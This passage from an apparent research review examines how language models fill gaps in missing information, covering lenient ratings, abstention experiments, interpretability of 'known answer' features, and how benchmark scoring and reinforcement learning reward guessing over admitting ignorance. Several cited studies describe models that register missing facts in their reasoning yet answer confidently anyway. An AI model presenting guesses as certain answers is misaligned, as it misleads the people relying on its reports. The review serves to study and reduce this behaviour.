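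All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may agree with reviewers more often. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Evaluation of Risk-of-Bias*, Nagao and Kawakita (2026) tested three models on 180 trials. ChatGPT-5 matched the reviewers' overall rating about 60% of the time, compared with 45% for ChatGPT-4o and 43% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates don't show whether ChatGPT-5 was more favourable or stricter than the reviewers in the other 40% of cases.

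### Marks for explanations of risk

In the merchant-risk study *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, LLM judges scored written explanations higher than payment experts did. Five models each wrote short explanations of what makes a type of business a low or high risk for a payment company. The same five models, and later the experts, marked those explanations out of ten on criteria such as accuracy, clarity and completeness. An explanation of why casinos are a very high risk can therefore score nine. The higher scores show that the models marked the explanations more leniently than the experts did, but not whether the models expected merchants to turn out well.

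The models also differed in how they rated their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its own explanations 0.77 points higher than the other models did, and Grok 4 rated its own 0.71 points higher. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated their own about 0.3 points lower than the other models did, and these two came closest to the human experts. Hiding the authors' names shrank such differences by about a quarter. The researchers withheld nothing else from the judges, and authorship doesn't count as missing information here because it has no bearing on the quality of an explanation.

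The study does check the risk rankings in the models' explanations against four years of payment data. For four of the five models, the ranking of business types agreed fairly well with the data, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.77. But a ranking can't show whether a model is optimistic, because a model that put every risk at half its true level would still rank the businesses perfectly.

The cybersecurity forecasts mentioned earlier are more relevant, because the models estimated the danger itself and put it lower than the human experts did. Their estimates would be optimistic only if the experts' were closer to the truth, and neither can be checked against an outcome because the risk has yet to materialise.

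### Rating people, with and without a standard

*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) comes closer to supplying a right answer. Companies have long known that managers rate staff too kindly and cluster their ratings around the middle of the scale. Rilke and Sliwka tested whether a model would do the same by giving GPT-5-mini three tasks with progressively firmer evidence of performance.

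In the first, the model rated the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, a list of large American companies. The prompt contained a name, a company and a five-point scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". About 60% of the executives got the middle mark, the average was 3.4, and the model almost never used the bottom mark. These ratings look lenient, but that is hard to prove because most of the executives may have met expectations.

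Rilke and Sliwka therefore tried a second scale, on which 5 meant the best fifth of S&P 500 chief executives and 1 meant the worst fifth, so the correct average was 3. GPT-5-mini's average was 3.57. It put 0.2% of the executives in the worst fifth and 3.4% in the next fifth up, when each should have contained 20%. Asking the model about five executives at once spread the ratings out more and raised the share in the worst fifth to 0.8%, but the average also rose, to almost 3.7.

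This is one of the clearest cases of a model rating too favourably, because the error doesn't depend on anybody else's opinion. The connection with missing information is less clear. The prompt contained no facts about performance, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. But Rilke and Sliwka didn't compare ratings of executives made with and without company results, so the model might have rated them just as favourably with a full set of accounts.

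The second task used written applications for three entry-level jobs. The researchers varied the quality of the applications rather than how much they disclosed. GPT-5-mini wrote them at preset quality levels, and a separate copy of the model rated them without being given the levels. Its ratings were again lenient on the vaguely worded scale. When it was given a target distribution to match and shown five applications together, its ratings came quite close to the target.

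For the third task, Rilke and Sliwka went back to an experiment from 2024 in which online workers did a simple job and other people rated them. The raters didn't see a worker's true performance, only a noisy numerical signal of it. That makes it possible to calculate the best rating. If performance and noise both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a worker's performance is

*w* × signal + (1 − *w*) × average of all workers,

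where

*w* = variance of performance / (variance of performance + variance of noise).

Suppose, for illustration, that workers score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 10, *w* is one half, and a worker whose signal is 70 should get a 60. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, *w* falls to one fifth and the same worker should get a 54. With no signal, the worker should get a 50. For a worker whose signal is 30, the right ratings in these three cases are 40, 46 and 50. A poor performer's rating should therefore rise as the evidence gets weaker. Someone who compared only the ratings would mistake this for growing generosity.

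The human raters were lenient when they knew that their rating would decide a worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini, given the same incomplete information, was far more accurate. It showed no leniency and came very close to the calculated best ratings, whether or not the prompt mentioned the bonus. Rilke and Sliwka explain that concern for the worker affected the model's ratings less, and that the model made fewer mistakes in combining the signal with the average. The people in this comparison were online raters, not experienced managers, but they and the model were scored against the same reference answer, and the people leaned towards good news. The overall accuracy figure doesn't directly test what happens as the signals get noisier, though a strong lean at any level of noise would have made it hard for the model to come so close to the best ratings.

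On the job applications, GPT-5-mini seems to have lacked a standard for "exceeds expectations" rather than facts about the applicant. It had the full applications but still rated them leniently until it had a target distribution and rival candidates to compare. This suggests a different reading from the popular claim, which the three tasks together might seem to support because the model was generous when it had only a name to go on and accurate when it had numbers.

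## How a language model fills a gap

GPT-5-mini could rate chief executives without any facts about their performance because a language model produces a rating the same way it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next.

### From prediction to a definite answer

Suppose a family doctor has removed a mole from a patient's back, and a letter to the patient about it breaks off at "The laboratory found that the mole was". A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To simplify with made-up numbers, say the only options are "benign" at 90% and "malignant" at 10%. A program picks one token, either the most likely one or a random one weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the letter. The model then predicts the next token from the longer text. Once the letter contains "benign", the model will probably go on to write that no further treatment is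 needed.

The finished letter reads as smoothly as one based on a real laboratory report, and nothing in it shows the 10% chance of "malignant". A reader could find that figure only by inspecting the probabilities or by running the model many times and counting the results. Counting can mislead, because many programs use a setting called *temperature*, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.7, the chance of "malignant" falls from 10% to about 4%. At temperatures close to zero, the model writes "benign" almost every time.

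As with the lost blood tests, the typical value is good news here only because most moles are harmless, and it would be bad news at a clinic where most were malignant. For a model, though, "typical" means typical of its training text, which may not match real life. Medical journals, for example, cover rare diseases far more often than doctors see them.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) includes an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, the model wrote "Pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues know of no sportsman by that name, but a sport was a sensible prediction because such sentences nearly always end with one. When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name.

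Post-training makes an admission of ignorance a likely response, but the model may still guess. A reasoning model has another chance to avoid guessing, because it may write in its reasoning that the fact is missing before it answers.

### Measuring the hidden spread

Statisticians call filling in missing values *imputation*. In multiple imputation, they fill each gap several times with different plausible values, and the variation in the results indicates how much the missing data matter. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) applies this idea to language models. If a model answers the same question many times, its answers should vary more when it has less information.

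Filling in a single value hides this variation. Van Buuren gives body mass index as an example. Suppose a survey lacks this figure for 100 adults, and similar adults average 27. If an analyst enters 27 for all 100, none of them will count as obese, because obesity starts at 30.

To test a language model, van Buuren took 400 passages from SQuAD, a reading test in which every answer is a phrase from the passage. GPT-4o-mini answered one question about each passage, with five different amounts of the text available, from all of it down to none. It answered ten times at each level, in one to three words. van Buuren then calculated two measures of how much the answers varied. "Confidence" was the share of the ten answers that matched the commonest one. *Entropy* takes all the answers into account:

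*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of each different answer. If all ten agree, *H* is zero. Asked for the theme of Super Bowl 50 without the passage, the model gave four different guesses, one of them 40% of the time and the others 20% each. Confidence was therefore 0.4 and entropy 1.33. With the passage, it gave the right answer, "Golden anniversary", every time.

The questions fell into four groups:

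| Group | Answers without the passage | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | The same right answer every time | 54 (13.5%) |
| Biased | The same wrong answer every time | 41 (10.2%) |
| Uncertain | Varied | 175 (43.8%) |
| Other | Did not fit the other groups | 130 (32.5%) |

"Biased" here means consistently wrong, regardless of whether the answer is good or bad news. For example, when asked what AFC stands for without seeing the passage, the model answered "Asian Football Confederation" every time. That is a typical meaning and a reasonable guess, but the passage was about American football. Across the memorised and biased groups, the model answered 95 questions consistently without the text. It was wrong on 41 of them (43%), and running it repeatedly would not expose these errors.

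van Buuren also looked separately at 148 questions that the model answered correctly with the whole passage but inconsistently without it. When the passage was gone, accuracy fell to 5% and confidence only to 52%. van Buuren describes this as confidence staying high, which is a little harsh. These questions were chosen because the ten answers agreed when the model had the whole passage, so confidence had fallen from 100%. The answers did spread out as information disappeared, but far less than the loss of accuracy warranted, and the temperature of 0.7 will have narrowed the spread. Entropy was a better guide to accuracy, though not by much. With half the passage, it explained 24% of the variation in accuracy across all 400 questions, compared with 19% for confidence.

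The experiment used one small, older model and required very short answers, which left little room to point out that the passage was missing. It is still useful for evaluators because it shows that a model can have a range of possible answers while each user sees only one.

### Gap-filling as a reading of the task

People who leave out details often want the other party to fill them in. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. A model that never guessed would have to ask about all of those details.

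In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models followed building instructions that were sometimes incomplete. One speaker expected listeners to infer the missing details from context, and GPT did so in 98% of cases, Claude in 92% and Gemini in 89%. The models and human participants both gave lower certainty ratings when an instruction was incomplete. A second speaker meant everything literally, but the models still favoured the interpretation that context suggested, which was often wrong.

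Models are better at guessing unstated requirements about format than conditional ones, which apply only in particular circumstances. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, models met unstated requirements more than 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. The share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. This difference could make answers look optimistic, since a travel plan without a weather warning reads as if the weather will be fine. But the paper didn't separate warnings from other conditional requirements, so this is only a possibility.

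A language model can fill a gap in a question and still cite sources that support its answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three deep research agents, AI systems that search for documents and write long reports from them. The researchers removed details from the questions or made them vaguer, such as by changing "non-aspirin NSAIDs" to "pain relievers". The resulting reports met the original need less well. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the share of cited documents that supported their claims didn't change significantly. The agents drew their search terms less from the user's question and more from what the models had learned in training. Even when an agent recognised that something was missing, it often carried on without asking. The user then gets an accurate report on a slightly different question, a mismatch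 that is harder to spot than an invented fact.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested whether an instruction could change this default. The models had to answer three-part questions using short reference texts. In one case, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough. The reference text might cover the first two parts but not mention averages. Each model answered 30 such cases five times each. Some reference texts covered all three parts, and others left out one or two. An LLM judge checked each part separately. Any factual claim about a part the text didn't cover counted as unsupported, even if it was true.

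Mohammadi first told the models only that they were advisory assistants and that the text was their reference material. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1, an older open model, about 90%. Mohammadi then told them to answer only from the material and to say so if it didn't cover part of the question, and the rates fell to 0% and 6%. However, Llama now also withheld answers to 7% of the parts that the text did cover. A stronger judge was stricter, but the rates still fell sharply, from 85% to 2% for Claude and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

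An instruction can't give a model a new ability, so both models must already have been able to hold back. The high default rates reflect how they interpreted the task. A human adviser given a leaflet and a question might also add what they knew from elsewhere, unless told not to. So an evaluator who leaves out such an instruction is partly testing how the model interprets its job.

With the instruction in place, most of the remaining errors were answers that made a stronger claim than the source. The text said that many job sites prohibit bots, and a model answered with a flat "no". Where the text required "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract", a model told the user that explicit consent was necessary. Both answers are stricter than the source, but Mohammadi also designed some cases to lead models to a welcome conclusion, such as that a visa surcharge makes healthcare free for the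 whole family. The study didn't count how many claims were welcome, so it is evidence that models fill gaps, but not that they fill them optimistically.

The pilot was also small, and its gaps were unusually easy to spot because the model only had to compare the question with a short text. It is harder to notice what is missing from a patient's record, which doesn't come with a list of everything it should contain.

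### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Reasoning models sometimes write that a fact is missing and then answer as if they had it. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often two open models do this on questions in mathematics, history, science and medicine that lacked a necessary fact. An LLM judge read each model's working to see whether it mentioned the missing fact, and another check recorded whether the model abstained in its final answer.

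The researchers also tested an instruction to check first whether all the necessary information was there and to point out anything missing. The table below is calculated from their published rates. It assumes that a model had detected the gap whenever it abstained, which was true of all 200 abstentions the researchers checked by hand.

| Result on incomplete questions | DeepSeek, no instruction | DeepSeek, with instruction | Qwen, no instruction | Qwen, with instruction |
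|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 19% | 53% | 21% | 66% |
| Mentioned the gap but answered | 27% | 4% | 32% | 7% |
| Never mentioned the gap | 55% | 44% | 47% | 27% |

(Some columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

Without the instruction, both models answered more often than not after mentioning that something was missing. The instruction nearly eliminated this behaviour, which supports the idea that answering is a default. It was less effective at making the models notice gaps, and telling a model what to do with a known gap can't help if it hasn't found the gap. Even with the instruction, DeepSeek overlooked the missing fact in 44% of the questions.

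The instruction caused few false abstentions. DeepSeek declined 0.4% of the complete questions and Qwen 1.2%, although accuracy also fell by about three percentage points for both. The researchers then trained the models to label each question "answerable" or "unanswerable" before attempting a solution. Abstention on incomplete questions rose to 88% for DeepSeek and 72% for Qwen, but the models also declined more of the complete ones, 8% and 5%.

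Training can also teach a model to ask for missing information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, rewarded a small model for questions that drew out facts the user hadn't given. Documents written using the answers to its questions scored 0.65 for meeting the user's requirements, compared with 0.50 when the untrained version asked.

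*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, similarly recognised ambiguity but rarely acted on it. The test used questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Most models could identify such questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them, often 60% to 80% of the time. But when asked to answer the questions, they typically gave a direct answer more than 95% of the time, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

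Most of the models called many clear questions ambiguous too, so their success at identifying ambiguous ones overstates how well they could tell the two apart. The question-answering prompt also asked for an answer, which gave them a reason to answer even when a question was ambiguous.

### Familiar names and the start of a reply

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that information is missing. They use software to break this activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see whether the model's answer changes.

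In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal signals that indicate whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question. Changing these signals could make a model refuse questions about familiar things or invent details about unfamiliar ones. They found the signals in a model trained only to predict text, but the same signals also affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that post-training made use of an existing mechanism.

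Lindsey and colleagues traced how such signals work in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default when a user asks a question. An unfamiliar name like Michael Batkin strengthens them, and the model apologises. A familiar name like Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

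The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

If something similar happens with incomplete cases, it could explain why models overlook missing facts. A 58-year-old man with chest pain is a familiar kind of patient whether or not his record includes a troponin result, so a signal that responds to familiar subjects might suppress "I can't answer" even when the deciding fact is absent. None of these studies tested this, and the researchers warn that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts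 they try, and they had to change the features by large amounts to affect the answers.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied missing information directly. They gave ten open models three sets of questions, including some questions whose supporting text lacked the answer. For each question, they compared the model's score for the most likely first token of a definite answer with its score for the most likely first token of an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know". The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 98% of the time.

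These scores for a definite answer were usually lower when the question was unanswerable, so the models detected the problem to some degree. But they still leaned towards an answer on an average of 27% of these questions, ranging from 11% to 41% by model. A model processes text in a series of layers. The parts that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than the parts that favoured abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the result.

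The same models also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the questions they could have answered, so they erred in both directions. Strengthening the parts that favoured abstention reduced false commitments from 30% to 20% but raised false abstentions from 32% to 42%. A small separate program that read the individual signals cut false abstentions to 13% and made more correct decisions overall. So these models contained better information about whether to answer than their first words reflected.

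Refusals can also depend on a superficial cue. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked a small Qwen model 784 factual questions. The model refused 147, all about events after its training data ended, and nearly all the questions about such events mentioned a year. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, and answered 102 of them incorrectly.

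Kazei could partly predict from the model's internal state whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, before it wrote a word. Changing that state made most wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of the replies went on to refuse, and the rest went back to answering the question. Forcing the model to start with the opening words of a refusal worked equally well.

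## How training rewards answering over admitting ignorance

In many of these experiments, the models showed some sign of detecting that information was missing, but answered anyway. One explanation is that developers score models in a way that rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or blank answer earns nothing, guessing is better than leaving a question blank whenever the guess has any chance of being right. People learn outside school that bluffing can be embarrassing, but on this account, models are always graded as if they were taking an exam.

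### The price of a wrong answer

The usual remedy is to take points away for errors. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points, "I don't know" scores zero, and the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). An examiner who wants answers only when the model is more than *t* confident should therefore set the penalty at

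*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

This threshold works like the treatment threshold in the clinic. The point for a right answer corresponds to the benefit of treating an ill patient, and the penalty for a wrong answer corresponds to the harm of treating a healthy one. The table shows the expected score from answering at two levels of confidence.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Score if 30% confident | Score if 80% confident |
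|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain grading) | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

A model that is 30% confident gains 0.3 points on average by guessing under plain grading and loses 1.8 when the threshold is 0.75.

Most tests that developers use to compare models follow the first row. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential ones and found that nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, an LLM judge gives replies to real users a mark out of ten. Under its instructions, the judge gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help to solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as invented facts. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

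A later version of the work shows that penalizing errors can reverse the ranking of two models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

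The researchers then told both models never to abstain. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Only about one in eleven of its extra answers was right, but that raised its accuracy to 21.8%, putting it slightly ahead of o4-mini under grading that counts only correct answers.

This scoring can also discourage developers from fixing the problem. The same researchers tried a simple safeguard that has a model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. When each error lost a point, the safeguard raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.21 per question, but it cut plain accuracy from 49% to 36%. A developer who chose by accuracy would drop the safeguard.

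All this shows that developers have an incentive but not how far they have followed it, and GPT-5-mini's many abstentions suggest that they haven't always done so. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, the opposite of what these tests reward. The argument also concerns facts the model never learned, such as an obscure birthday, more than facts missing from a case, and Kalai and colleagues leave out errors that depend on context the user didn't supply. But the scoring works the same way for both. If the answer key lists a diagnosis for a patient whose test result is missing, a model can earn the point only by naming a diagnosis.

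### Telling the model the rule

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. In the 2026 experiments, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that abstained on every question.

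Smaller open models did worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four open models, each at three points in its post-training. Each prompt contained a factual question and a rule such as "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", and stated the credit for abstaining. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

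| Stated threshold | Without the added line | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

A model that followed the rule would abstain more often as the threshold rises down each column, but these models abstained slightly less often. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points without the added line and by 0.8 points with it. At the 75% threshold, adding the line raised the rate from 20% to 91%, even though the line doesn't specify how sure the model should be.

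Some individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure shouldn't answer it when it needs to be 90% sure. Without the added line, the models made at least one such reversal on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and one version did so on 40%.

The models might have failed because they couldn't tell how likely they were to be right. To check, Moon showed each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model with a 70% chance of being correct should answer under a 50% threshold and abstain under a 90% one. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, the models averaged 0.037. They did somewhat better, at 0.182, when the prompt contained no actual question or answer, so they had some grasp of the rule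 in the abstract.

With the added line, the same models became too reluctant to answer, attempting only 7% of the questions at the 50% threshold. Moon also asked each model whether its own answer was true, corrected the resulting probability using questions with known answers, and then applied the 50% threshold to it instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. With this procedure, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. So the models had information about their own accuracy that they didn't fully use when deciding whether to answer. The procedure was less reliable when Moon derived the correction from one set of questions and applied it to another, and it sometimes scored lower than abstaining every time.

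Training on the rule only partly helped. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3, to answer or decline correctly at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, a threshold not used in its training, it answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50% threshold. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But in both versions, asking for a reply of a few words raised the share of questions answered at the 75% threshold from 5% or less to about 93%.

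These results come from models with 3 to 8 billion weights, but the frontier models in the 2026 experiments did respond to the threshold. Abstention also had little room to rise once it had reached 93%. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the added line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

### Problems that always have an answer

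Test scores influence training indirectly, through developers' choices, but reinforcement learning builds a similar incentive into the training itself. Developers give a model a math or programming problem, let it make several attempts, and have a program compare each result with the known answer. They then adjust the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely.

In one common method, the size of the adjustment for an attempt depends on

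(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times. Two attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while five wrong answers and one "I don't know" get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each attempt's value is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The right attempts get +1.73 and become more likely, and the other six get −0.58 and become less likely. "I don't know" becomes less likely in this way whenever another attempt succeeds. If no attempt succeeds, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem and "I don't know" becomes no more likely.

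The choice of training problems makes this worse. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) point out in *Abstain-R1* that most reinforcement learning for reasoning assumes every problem has a solution. Such training never penalizes a model for inventing a missing number, because none of the problems have one missing. The model can safely assume throughout training that every question has an answer, and it carries that assumption over to users' incomplete questions.

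Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this by having another model make competition problems unanswerable, usually by removing a condition. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. The original problem states the first number, but the altered version doesn't, so many answers fit. A model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers, did the algebra correctly and answered 37.

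Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Standard training still almost eliminated that reply. Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward, restored it in three of four models. The table shows how often each model declined to answer 246 unanswerable problems that people had checked.

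| Model | Standard training | 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% |

The three larger models also declined 70% to 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although they had trained only on mathematics. The main comparison includes no answerable factual questions, so the models may have become more likely to say "I don't know" to any question. Accuracy on solvable mathematics mostly fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, and by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition problems. Some loss is to be expected, because about 13% of the rewritten problems in a checked sample weren't properly unanswerable.

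### How much abstention reasoning models lost

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test from this period, with 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that nobody could answer as written. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and on one set of medical questions the models almost never abstained when they should have.

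Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Allowing one of the reasoning models to reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but it abstained no more often on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and less often on another. Much as in the experiments on detecting gaps, the models' reasoning often included uncertainty that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally registered that a problem was unsolvable but still did not abstain.

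The 24% comes from only two pairs of models from early 2025. Their developers also trained both reasoning models to imitate worked solutions from other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The model abstained less often after the final stage, in which it earned rewards for answers that a program could check.

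But for questions that lacked a necessary detail, Tülu 3 had already lost much of its tendency to abstain in the first stage of post-training, when it learned from demonstrations of good answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that few of those demonstrations involved incomplete questions. If so, reinforcement learning is only part of the cause, because a model trained on thousands of complete questions with full answers can also learn by imitation to answer rather than abstain.

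### Laypeople and reasoning models compared

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same kinds of incomplete questions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They recruited 126 people online and analysed responses from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant marked six questions, some in school mathematics and some requiring common sense, as "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then gave the answer or explained what was missing.

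The participants recognised unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. Every reasoning model in the comparison abstained less reliably than the participants did. The models tended to write at least as much working for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, although they had usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of it. The rest was largely redundant, and may have led some models to answer anyway.

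Tsvilodub and colleagues then compared reasoning models from six families with their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained to follow requests but not to reason at length. The instruction-tuned versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models were better at answering. This supports the idea that reasoning training makes models favour answering. But the published statistic measures the gap between the two abilities, so part of the change could come from better answering rather than worse abstention.

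The human result is weaker evidence that professionals are cautious than it may seem. The participants were laypeople, and the researchers had shown them examples of unanswerable questions because people might otherwise hesitate to abstain. They then marked each question as answerable or unanswerable. The researchers also warned the models that information might be missing, but the models had to write a reply instead of choosing between two labels. The analysis also left out a third of the human participants, and those who remained were probably the more careful ones.

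Even with this help, the participants were better at recognising answerable mathematics questions than unanswerable ones. Participants and models both filled in missing information, but in different ways, neither of which favours optimistic answers. A person asked who the prime minister is might name their own country's, whereas a model was more likely to estimate a missing number, such as how many students a campus usually has.

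### Rewards for stopping

If training caused the problem, a different reward should reduce it. Tsvilodub and colleagues designed one that depends on whether the model was right to answer or abstain, and on how much it wrote after first noticing a gap. It equals

0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*,

where accuracy is 1 or 0, *n* is the number of sentences in the working and *k* is the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that notices a gap in sentence 10, writes 40 sentences and then abstains earns 0.63. If it had stopped after sentence 12, it would have earned 0.92. A model that noticed the same gap, wrote 40 sentences and guessed would earn 0.13.

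The researchers used this reward to train four small reasoning models on questions of which about 60% were unanswerable. Abstention performance rose by an average of 14.7% according to the paper's abstract (17.5 percentage points according to the results section), and the models' reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. Two simpler rewards, one for accuracy alone and one that also penalised length, improved abstention as well. All three gave credit for abstaining correctly, and that credit may matter more than the formula. The main advantage of the researchers' reward was that it shortened the reasoning with little loss of accuracy, whereas the length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points.

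Liang and colleagues trained a model to recognize unanswerable questions and identify what information was missing. On these questions, it received 0.3 points for writing "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly identified what was missing. On answerable questions, it received 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lost a point for "I don't know". The model had only 3 billion weights but handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1.

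Such rewards also determine how sure a model must be that a problem is unanswerable before it abstains. Suppose a model can solve half of the answerable problems and isn't sure whether the current one is answerable. Under Shi and colleagues' reward, abstaining earns more on average once the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds one third. Under Liang and colleagues' reward, that chance must exceed 60% if the model can say exactly what is missing, and 83% if it can't. Two developers could therefore train the same model on the same questions with different rewards, and one assistant would be more cautious than the other.

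### Confident answers and the people who rate them

Many everyday requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers train the language model using people's preferences between replies. Often they first train a *reward model*, which predicts those preferences and can score new replies. If the people comparing replies prefer confident ones, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly, and the language model will learn to write confident replies.

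The evidence for this step is indirect. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewards biased towards definite, confident responses may explain why longer reasoning reduced abstention, but they didn't test the idea. Moon used multiple-choice questions to measure overconfidence, the gap between the probability a model gave its chosen option and its accuracy, before and after preference training. The gap widened in all four open models, by 9.3 percentage points on average. Accuracy hardly changed, so the increase came mainly from higher confidence.

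This change looks superficial, because a single adjustment to the models' temperature setting removed nearly all of it. The models still distinguished their safer answers from their riskier ones about as well as before. Their scores under the stated 75% rule improved over the same stage of training but stayed below zero. Moon did not examine a reward model or the raters' preferences, so the experiment can't show that a preference for confident replies caused the increase.

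### Definite answers and favourable ones

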